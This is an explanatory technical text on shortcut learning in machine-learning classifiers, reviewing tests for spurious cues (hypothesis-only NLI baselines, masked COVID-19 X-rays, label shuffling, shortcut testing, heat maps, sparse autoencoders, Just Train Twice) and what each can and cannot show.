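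Shah and colleagues' shuffling tests were easy to interpret because their features were independent of one another. In real data, shuffling one column can produce impossible examples, such as a ward patient scanned on the emergency department's machine. Some of the drop in performance may then reflect how the network handles strange inputs. When two columns carry the same information, shuffling either one may have little effect even if the network relies heavily on that information. The auditor should shuffle such columns together.

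### Removing the construct and training again

Another test removes the part of the input that contains the construct and trains a new classifier on the rest. Any accuracy above chance must then come from something else.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, applied this test to sentence pairs. Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on both sentences, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should not be able to tell whether it follows. They trained fastText, a simple program that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. The hypotheses came from MultiNLI and from SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are photo captions.

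| Test set | Always guessing the most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The clues came from the crowd workers' habits. To write a hypothesis that a caption entailed, workers often replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". To write a neutral one, they added a reason or a purpose. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, because for a caption about two dogs in a field they gave "animals outdoors" as an entailed example and puppies running "to catch a stick" as a neutral one. Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral.

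No single clue explains the result, since even the words most strongly linked to contradiction in MultiNLI each appeared in less than 8% of the contradictions. This may be one reason why discouraging reliance on negation did little to improve results on MultiNLI's worst group, as Bell and colleagues found.

Later work has found the same weakness in text written by language models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis reached high accuracy on such datasets. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share some patterns. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still among the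 strongest clues to contradiction in SNLI.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020) ran a similar test on images in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. In most studies at the time, all the COVID-19 images came from one public collection and the other images came from elsewhere. Maguolo and Nanni covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an early image network, to identify which of four collections an image came from, including the COVID-19 collection of 144 images.

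In one version, the square was 300 pixels wide on an image whose shorter side was 360. In another, it was 240 pixels wide, but Maguolo and Nanni also evened out the contrast and trimmed the top and bottom of the image, in case the network was using contrast or image shape. The table gives the AUC for telling the COVID-19 collection from each of the others.

| Other collection | Large square | Smaller square, contrast and shape altered |
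|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| CheXpert, another large collection | 0.987 | 0.957 |
| X-rays of children | 0.993 | 0.974 |

The network learned to recognise which collection the data came from, not the disease. In a study where the collection determines the label, a network could score highly at "detecting COVID-19" in the same way. Removing two obvious cues made little difference, so the collections must have differed in other ways too.

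This test is difficult mainly because the mask must remove the whole construct and nothing else. A square in the middle of an X-ray can leave the edges of the lungs visible, and very ill patients may have tubes or wires elsewhere in the picture. A mask that follows the outline of the lungs can instead reveal something about them through its shape. Maguolo and Nanni's square had a fixed size, so its shape revealed nothing about the lungs.

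### Why success on partial input does not convict the full model

A classifier trained on hypotheses alone can only use clues in the hypothesis, while one given both sentences can also use the premise. Success on partial input therefore shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but another test is needed to show that the full model uses it.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested three full models. They called an example easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it didn't. The best full model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap is consistent with this, but, as in the invented audit, the hard examples may be more difficult even for a model that compares the sentences properly.

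Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used a more direct test in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model got right, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox was carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis followed. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times and get the rewritten example wrong.

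They tested RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, on 50 rewritten SNLI examples for each change of label.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

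The average accuracy is 73%, compared with 16% for a word-counting model that saw both sentences. RoBERTa therefore used the premise, even though its training data contained strong clues in the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% for neutral examples that became entailments. That figure comes from 50 examples and has a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance does not explain the gap. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary test set, and part of the drop to 73% may have occurred because it relied partly on the hypothesis.

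*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and datasets, including language models that learn from examples in the prompt. It found that full models sometimes rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data. A model can use both the premise and clues in the hypothesis, so it makes sense to measure how often it follows the clues when the two point to different labels.

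*Mask of Truth* tested classifiers trained on complete medical images. Some performed better when a mask hid the relevant region than when only that region was visible. This test gives more direct evidence about the original classifiers than one that retrains them. However, the classifiers had not been trained on masked images, and the two kinds of mask may themselves have affected performance to different degrees.

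### Why failure on partial input does not clear the dataset

A shortcut can involve both parts of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI. One of the words A, C and E went into the premise, and one of B, D and F went into the hypothesis. Together they gave away the label:

| Word in premise | With B | With D | With F |
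|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither word alone predicts the label. A classifier that sees both sentences can use the code to get every example right without understanding either sentence, but a classifier limited to one sentence cannot use it. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR rule has the same structure, though in their work the rule was the core feature.

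Feng and colleagues also found clues in the original SNLI that a hypothesis-only test misses. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% on the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. One of these examples had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the only word given from the premise was "camera". A reader could infer almost nothing from that word, but in the training data it tended to appear with smiling children, so "contradiction" was a good guess.

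The same limit applies to testing a single cue on its own. In Marty and colleagues' digit experiment, colour alone was useless, but networks with enough data combined it with patterns at the edge of the image. A low score on partial input can also mean that the test classifier was too weak, or had too little data, to find a cue that a larger network would use.

### Data from a new source

An auditor can train the classifier on data from some sources, such as hospitals, and test it on data from another, where the cue is linked to the label differently or not at all. A drop in accuracy at the new source can reveal a shortcut that nobody recorded.

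Test sources have to be chosen carefully, as Maguolo and Nanni's second experiment shows. They trained AlexNet to separate the COVID-19 collection from two of the other three collections, then tested it on the third and on held-out COVID-19 images. The lungs were still hidden, so a fair test should have given an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 when the new source was NIH and 0.62 when it was CheXpert, so some information about the collection still helped even though one of the two test sources was new.

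When the new source was X-rays of children, the AUC was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how Maguolo and Nanni had divided the COVID-19 images. They attribute this to the children's X-rays looking even less like the other two collections than the COVID-19 images did. A network that had learned to answer "COVID-19" for anything unlike those two collections would then give the children's X-rays higher scores than the COVID-19 images. An AUC well below 0.5, the level of guessing, can therefore be a sign of a shortcut.

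Collecting both classes in the same places is safer. Maguolo and Nanni cite a team that trained a model on its own COVID-19 and healthy X-rays and tested it on an independent set. The model's AUC was 0.80, much lower than the results from merged collections. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) examined 61 studies of COVID-19 imaging that had passed a quality screen and judged none of the models fit for clinical use because of flawed methods, biases or both.

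Accuracy can drop at a new source even if the classifier does not rely on a shortcut. The patients may be harder to diagnose, the labels may follow another standard, or the scanner may produce images unlike those in the training data. Accuracy can also hold steady when the classifier does rely on a shortcut, because the same cue may predict the label at both sources.

### Shuffled labels and the same analysis approach

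Shuffling the training labels at random and training again, a common check on classifiers, can show that something in the input predicts the label, but not whether it is a shortcut. If accuracy on a balanced two-class problem falls to about 50% after shuffling, the original score was not a fluke or a result of test data leaking into training. But shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything else, including the marker. In the audit, a network that had learned only the marker would fall from 90% to about 50%, and one that had learned to recognise pneumonia would also fall to about 50%.

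*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) proposes shuffling labels only among examples with the same value of the suspected cue. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) illustrates this by shuffling the women's labels among the women and the men's among the men. This preserves the link between gender and the label but removes any link between the label and other features within each gender. If a classifier trained on these labels still does better than guessing, the researchers conclude that it has learned the cue.

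That conclusion can be wrong, as *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) points out. In the audit, 90% of the scans with a marker show pneumonia. When the labels are shuffled within that group, a scan has its correct label with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the same is true of the scans without a marker. A network that ignored the marker could therefore still learn the signs of pneumonia from the shuffled labels.

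Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they train classifiers on brain scans to see whether activity differs between two tasks, because the classifier may pick up something else that differs, such as the order of the tasks. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) proposes running the identical analysis on three other kinds of data: the variables that define the experiment, additional measurements such as reaction times, and random numbers.

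Their simplest example has two tasks, A and B, and four runs of the experiment. A comes first in two of the runs and second in the other two. Suppose the task has no effect on the brain, but the measurement is always 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second. Both tasks then average 15, so a standard comparison of averages correctly finds no difference.

A classifier tested on one run at a time gets every answer wrong. If the held-out run has A first, the three training runs include only one with A first and two with B first. In those runs, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In the held-out run A is 10 and B is 20, and it misclassifies both. Görgen and colleagues find the cause by giving other data to the same analysis:

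| Data given to the classifier | Expected accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself, coded as 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Number of the run | 50% | 50% |
| Order of the trial within the run | 50% | 0% |
| Reaction times, which depend only on order | 50% | 0% |
| Random numbers | about 50% | about 50% |

Testing on random numbers does not reveal the problem, because they do not depend on the order of the trials. A standard comparison of average reaction times does not reveal it either, because the averages are the same for both tasks. The effect appears only with the same classifier and the same division into training and test runs. When Görgen and colleagues change the division so that each test set has equal numbers of runs in each order, the accuracy for trial order becomes 50%.

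Testing on random numbers does reveal faults in the analysis itself. In one experiment, 17 people pressed a button with the left or right finger while a scanner measured changes in blood flow in the brain. The classifier seemed to detect which finger they had used from regions all over the brain within two seconds of the press, although blood flow takes about four seconds to respond. When the researchers ran the analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers, 33% gave a statistically significant result instead of the expected 5%.

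The cause was that each run had 12 left presses but only 3 right ones, and the analysis averaged each group before classifying. An average of 3 measurements varies twice as much as an average of 12, and the classifier could use that difference to tell the groups apart. With equal numbers of presses, the share of significant results fell to 5.4%, and the early signal largely disappeared.

For the X-ray audit, the same analysis approach means training and testing a classifier on the marker alone, then on the patient's age, the date and any other recorded variable. The marker alone gives 90% accuracy, so an overall score of 91.3% is weak evidence that the network can recognise pneumonia. Görgen and colleagues caution that a variable that fails this check is only a possible explanation, and that the method cannot detect every problem.

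### Shortcut testing

Some attributes are partly legitimate evidence. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a network that uses age is not necessarily relying on a shortcut, and its accuracy may differ between age groups for other reasons. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes errors more unequal without improving performance much.

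Their method, shortcut testing, trains many versions of a network that differ in how strongly they encode the attribute:

1. Give the network a second output that predicts the patient's age, and train both outputs together.
2. Multiply the age output's influence on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor encourages those layers to encode age, and a negative one discourages it.
3. Freeze the shared layers and train a new linear model to predict age from them. A small average error means that they encode age strongly.
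4. Measure how much the network's rates of missed cases and false alarms change with age.
5. Repeat for many factors, and check whether the networks that encode age more strongly also have more unequal errors.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks to detect pleural effusion on NIH X-rays, one for each combination of 25 factors and five random seeds. They repeated this on two altered training sets, one with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion and one with almost none. A negative correlation between the age-prediction error and the inequality indicates a shortcut.

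| Training data | Age difference between classes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.116, not significant |

The method gave the expected results when the researchers strengthened or removed the link. The experiment also confirms that encoding an attribute is different from relying on it. Among networks that predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed per decade of age by 1.6% after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

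Brown and colleagues also tested a network that recognises skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. But the correlation was −0.177 and not statistically significant, so they concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the missed cases. Acne may look different in older people, for example, or the training data may have included too few of them.

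The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The X-ray result was statistically significant, while the acne result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.075, against the usual limit of 0.05). Training more networks on the skin images might have changed the conclusion. Brown and colleagues say that the method detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how much it matters. The method also fails if changing the factor doesn't change the encoding much, or if some age groups are too small to measure errors reliably.

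### An order for the tests

The tests that don't require training a new network come first. An auditor can stop early if the evidence already justifies fixing the data, but a single negative result is a poor reason to stop.

1. **Predict the label from the recorded variables alone**, with the same division into training and test data as the real classifier. This takes minutes, and developers can do it before they train anything large.
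2. **Calculate accuracy by group**, with intervals, for each combination of label and cue. If the conflict group has only 20 examples, look for more before drawing conclusions about the size of the gap.
3. **Edit, swap or shuffle the cue** in the existing test data, with a control edit for comparison. This needs some preparation but no training.
4. **Train on inputs without the construct.** One extra training run shows how much the rest of the input gives away.
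5. **Train on balanced data**, and on an equally small sample with the original mix. Two more runs show whether the conflict examples are simply harder.
6. **Test on a new source** that has both classes. Collecting and labelling the data can take months. Like training on inputs without the construct, this test can expose a cue that nobody recorded or suspected, and it uses the real classifier. If suitable data already exist, do it straight after the second step.
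7. **Use shortcut testing** when the attribute may be legitimate evidence and the earlier results are ambiguous. Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks for each dataset, so for a large network this may cost more than everything else combined.

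## Can explanation methods and automatic search find shortcuts nobody suspected?

Most tests on data require someone to suspect a particular cue already, and the few that don't can show that something is wrong but not which cue is responsible. Researchers have tried to identify unsuspected cues by explaining individual predictions and by using programs to search the data or the network's mistakes.

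### How a heat map divides up a prediction

A heat map colours each part of an input by its importance for one prediction. Importance is simple to calculate for a linear model, because the model's score is a sum of contributions from each part.

A deep network has no such sum to read off. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) constructs one by working backwards from the output. It divides the score among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels:

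Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j's activation. If unit j has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, their shares are 1.5 and 0.5. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score.

Other heat maps use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The two approaches can rank features differently. In the ridge regression example with λ at 1, the gradient for each feature is its weight, so a gradient map would rank the core feature above the shortcut, although the shortcut contributes more.

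Dividing the score among the inputs can also mislead. In the earlier example, where a photograph's brightness cancels out of the score, suppose the evidence from the bird's shape is 2 and the brightness is 5. The two inputs then contribute 7 and −5, so the map strongly highlights the second input, which contains only brightness.

### A watermark on the horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to compare a pretrained neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs in 20 classes. A Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patterns in different areas of an image and passes the summary to a linear model. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher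 vector classifier.

The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heat maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright watermark from the same online collection. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after the researchers removed the watermark from the picture, and it labelled a sports car "horse" after they added the watermark. The neural network did not rely on the watermark, but researchers had used these photographs as a benchmark for years without noticing the watermark.

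Finding the watermark required someone to look at the right heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heat maps automatically:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small grid, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the ones most like it, and use the links to divide the maps into groups. A matrix built from the links has an eigenvalue near zero for each well-separated group, so a jump in the sorted eigenvalues suggests how many groups there are.
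4. Have a person look at each group and work out what its members share.

This produced four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; watermarks on portrait images; and watermarks on landscape images. Grouping the photographs themselves did not separate out the watermarks.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The researchers had padded the photographs to make them square by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands, and the network used them to recognise the class. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The team had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing the shortcut.

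The aeroplane result is good evidence that explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, because nobody had planted it and editing the images confirmed it. It doesn't show how many other shortcuts the method missed. The shrunken maps resemble one another only when the classifier uses the same part of the frame in each image, so SpRAy probably suits watermarks and borders better than cues that move around or have no location.

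### When the user does not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanation methods on shortcuts they had planted (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. In each case they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

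To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to test images that the network had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, they counted the network as relying on the cue. In the sound networks they trained for comparison, fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then measured how similar the heat maps were, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The table gives results for the tag on hand X-rays. The first column covers three common gradient methods, and the second covers guided backpropagation, a variant that ignores negative gradients as it works backward through the network.

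| Comparison | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Relying network's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Relying network's map of an untagged image, against the sound network's | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

A user who already suspects the tag can choose a tagged image and see the tag highlighted. But the tag is also highlighted, somewhat less strongly, for a network that ignores it. A highlighted cue is therefore a reason to test whether the network uses it, but doesn't prove that it does. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the user knew what to look for.

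The last row represents a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. That conclusion fits the results for guided backpropagation, whose maps look much the same for both networks. The other methods' maps differ more, by Adebayo and colleagues' own standard, which treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. But an ordinary user has only one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

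They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. These are the median answers:

| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Relying network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Relying network, warning |
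|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty network without a warning, and only the group that saw concept scores did so after one. Heat maps lowered the median for the faulty network from 4 to 3 and left it at 4 for the sound one, so they may have made people a little more doubtful. Seeing the training images that most affected a prediction made people equally cautious about both networks.

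Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. For an artificial task, they made a set of ideal heat maps and a set of pure noise. On the comparison in the last row of the heat-map table, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one.

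In their own test, a classifier took the place of the human user. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple drawings of shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart by their explanations, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. It was right 72% to 83% of the time when given heat maps and 80% to 89% when given influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

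Explanations therefore contain information about shortcuts that people often can't see. But the classifier had learned from networks with the same planted cue, so the shortcut was already known. The experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would recognise a different shortcut.

### Concepts and sparse autoencoders

The concept scores in the user study came from a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user collects images with and without a concept, such as stripes. A linear classifier trained on the network's activations separates the two sets, which gives a direction for the concept. The concept score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for that class.

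A probe shows only that information is present, while TCAV also measures an effect on the output. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than heat maps, but it did not detect the blur. TCAV works only for concepts the user thinks to test. When they left the planted cue off the list of concepts, the scores for the other concepts did not reveal a problem.

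A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidate shortcuts. It is a small network that learns to copy another network's activations through a wider layer, with a penalty that keeps most of that layer's units at or near zero. The penalty forces the autoencoder to describe each input with a few active units, which encourages each unit to represent one thing. This is meant to separate features that overlap in the original network's units.

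In the 2026 conference paper *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to remove known shortcuts. They trained it on activations from just before the final layer. They then set to zero the 1% of its units most strongly correlated with the shortcut, and passed the reconstructed activations to the unchanged final layer. The method needed 50 labelled images, 25 from each of two groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

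| Network and dataset | Unchanged | Units off, 50 labels | Units off, 100 labels | New last layer, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, skin lesions (ISIC) | 33.5% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 20.6% |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions (ISIC) | 38.6% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 45.6% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The result in the first row is striking because Le and colleagues gained only three points on ISIC by disconnecting a network's original shortcut units. The comparison is rough because the networks differed, but it suggests that the autoencoder separated the coloured patch from the lesion. The autoencoder helped AlexNet much less. With 800 labels, a new last layer reached 73.0%, nearly matching the result in the first row.

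However, the 50 labels record whether the shortcut is present, so someone must already have found the shortcut. To discover an unsuspected one with a sparse autoencoder, a person would have to look at the images that activate each unit and name what they share. Ahsan and colleagues did not test whether people can do this.

### Putting explanations into words

Language models can help name the features a classifier relies on. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, built a system that does this for sound classifiers. It silences parts of a recording to find the moments that most affect the prediction and keeps the top 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model then summarises the descriptions of 30 clips per class as a few recurring concepts, and the system keeps those that at least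 three of the six models support.

In the training clips chosen for the test, a target sound always occurred with a second sound that was absent from the other classes. The table shows the average of recall for the target class and recall for everything else.

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without it | Concept that matched the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter |
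| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The networks learned four of the five shortcuts, all except the clock. The system identified three of these clearly and one vaguely, and it correctly did not flag the clock.

It did report other odd concepts. For the applause network trained without laughter, the list was "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues think "beep" came from music cut off abruptly and "explosion" from a model mislabelling applause. Four models supported "beep" and only three supported "applause", so agreement between models did not identify the real sound. An auditor who did not know the answer would have had to investigate all four concepts.

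### Searching text, then testing what turns up

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search the data before they examine the classifier. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The system then works through these steps:

1. Run each program on the examples and keep the patterns associated with a label, provided that the association also holds in a separate part of the data.
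2. Check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
3. Have a language model remove the pattern from a text without changing the correct answer. A second language model checks the edit.
4. Measure whether the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

On MultiNLI, the search selected ten patterns, including negation in the hypothesis and words shared by the two sentences. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten, but the edits did not confirm that either network used it. A strong association in the data therefore does not reliably indicate what a particular network has learned.

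As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava searched film reviews labelled as positive or negative. They found words that strongly predicted the label, but none of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. This makes sense because the edit has to preserve the sentiment. For example, if "terrible" is replaced with "awful", the review still contains evidence that it is negative.

They also used the programs to sort CivilComments into groups and retrain BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human labels. Six of the patterns contained words for demographic groups, and together they covered all of the eight groups that people had labelled except "male" and "female".

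MultiNLI is an easy test of discovery because its problems with negation and shared words are well known, and the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on text describing them. The edits do not always preserve the correct answer, though 94 of the 100 checked did. When several patterns occur in the same text, the system removes them together, so the measured effect can overstate the importance of any one.

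### What a person still has to decide

None of these methods can determine whether a feature is part of what the classifier is meant to measure. Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026) tries to do this automatically in a small preprint, *Fairness is Not Flat*, by training a linear model and labelling an input as a shortcut if its weight is more than twice the average. On census income data, the rule flags capital gains, which had a weight of 23.6 against a threshold of 8.7.

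But profits from selling assets are reasonable evidence of a high income. The rule detects inputs with large weights, and a good core feature can have a large weight too. Someone who knows the task has to decide whether capital gains should count, as with whether crowd noise is part of applause. They also have to judge whether the link between capital gains and income will hold where people use the classifier.

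### Searching through mistakes

Another kind of search starts from the examples a network gets wrong. In the invented X-ray audit, the network misclassified 87 of 1,000 scans, and 60 of those 87 were in the conflict group. That group made up 10% of the scans but 69% of the mistakes, so an auditor who had never recorded the marker might find it by looking for what the mistakes have in common.

Programs can help find unsuspected shortcuts by grouping similar examples. Ravuru and Srivastava describe a method by Sohoni and colleagues that groups examples by a network's internal activations and then applies group DRO. The groups are only numbered, so a person has to work out what each one means. Bolaños and colleagues mention DOMINO, which looks for groups of related errors and describes them in words.

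If the audited network's errors in the conflict group are evenly split, they include 30 false alarms that all have the marker and 30 missed cases that all lack it. A person might notice the marker in the false alarms, but is less likely to notice its absence from the missed cases.

This kind of search also depends on the data containing exceptions to the shortcut. When q is zero, a network can use the shortcut without making any mistakes on held-out data from the same source. Mistakes also have other causes, such as the wrong hair-colour labels in CelebA.

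Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a network's mistakes without interpreting them. It trains a network once, usually for a short time, and lists the training examples that network gets wrong. It then trains a second network with extra weight on those examples. If the first network has learned little besides the shortcut, the list will contain much of the conflict group, without anyone having to label the training examples by group.

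The contents of the list depend on how long the network has trained. With Sagawa and colleagues' network, the list would have included 52 of the 56 waterbirds on land after one pass through the Waterbirds dataset, but none after 300 passes. Ravuru and Srivastava left Just Train Twice out of their CivilComments tests because BERT's error rate, about 3%, was too low for the method to work.

### Do networks learn shortcuts first?

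Using early mistakes this way assumes that the network learns the shortcut before the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved this for one small network, and the experiments with coloured digits showed the same order. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, add some evidence from sequences of measurements, such as heart signals. They planted a spike at the first point of every training example in one class and report that networks learned it early in training.

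However, all of these shortcuts were easy to learn. The spike was always in the same place and always indicated the correct class, so this experiment can't show what happens when the shortcut is harder to learn than the core feature.

The order may not always hold. Lim and colleagues found that a network without pretraining began by calling every Waterbirds image a landbird. At that stage its mistakes would be the 1,113 waterbirds, of which only 56, or 5%, are in the conflict group. The conflict group is also 5% of the whole training set, so a list of those mistakes would be no better than a random sample. It would also leave out all 184 landbirds on water.

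Marty and colleagues' digit experiment suggests that Just Train Twice could do harm. The shortcut in that experiment was a complicated combination of colour and edge patterns, and networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit instead. Such a network would misclassify the examples with flipped labels, which only the shortcut could predict. Just Train Twice would then give those examples extra weight, which could encourage the network to use the shortcut. Marty and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the length of training, so this prediction still needs testing.

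### What planted shortcuts prove about natural ones

Ibarra and colleagues mainly aimed to detect the spike automatically. To compute their score, they average the gradient of the loss at each time point over all the examples in a class, take the absolute values of these averages, and divide the largest by their sum. A high score means the network is unusually sensitive to a single time point.

They planted the spike in 40 datasets, and it clearly reduced the network's accuracy in 24. On the GunPoint dataset, for example, accuracy fell from 90% to 49%. With a threshold of 0.15, the score detected the spike in 19 of the 24 and flagged none of the same datasets when the spike was absent.

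The way the method was tested makes that clean record less impressive. The highest score on unmodified data was 0.146, and Ibarra and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the threshold. They also assume that the unmodified datasets contain no shortcuts of their own, so they would have counted any real shortcut the score flagged there as a false alarm. The method also looks for dependence on a single moment, which is the kind of shortcut they planted.

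Researchers plant shortcuts so that they know what a method should find. A method that misses an obvious planted cue, as happened with Adebayo and colleagues' blurred background, is unlikely to do better on subtle ones. Success on planted cues is weaker evidence that a method will work on natural data. Most planted cues are distinct, unlike the many signs of the hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, and match the label with few or no exceptions. The audio study is closer to real conditions because it used natural sounds. Its vaguest description was of wind, a companion sound with no distinct beginning or end.

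The same problem makes it hard to interpret a search that finds nothing. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched a dataset used to evaluate reward models, which score the answers of language models. In the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of their 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. They say they cannot tell whether there was no shortcut to find or their programs could not express one.

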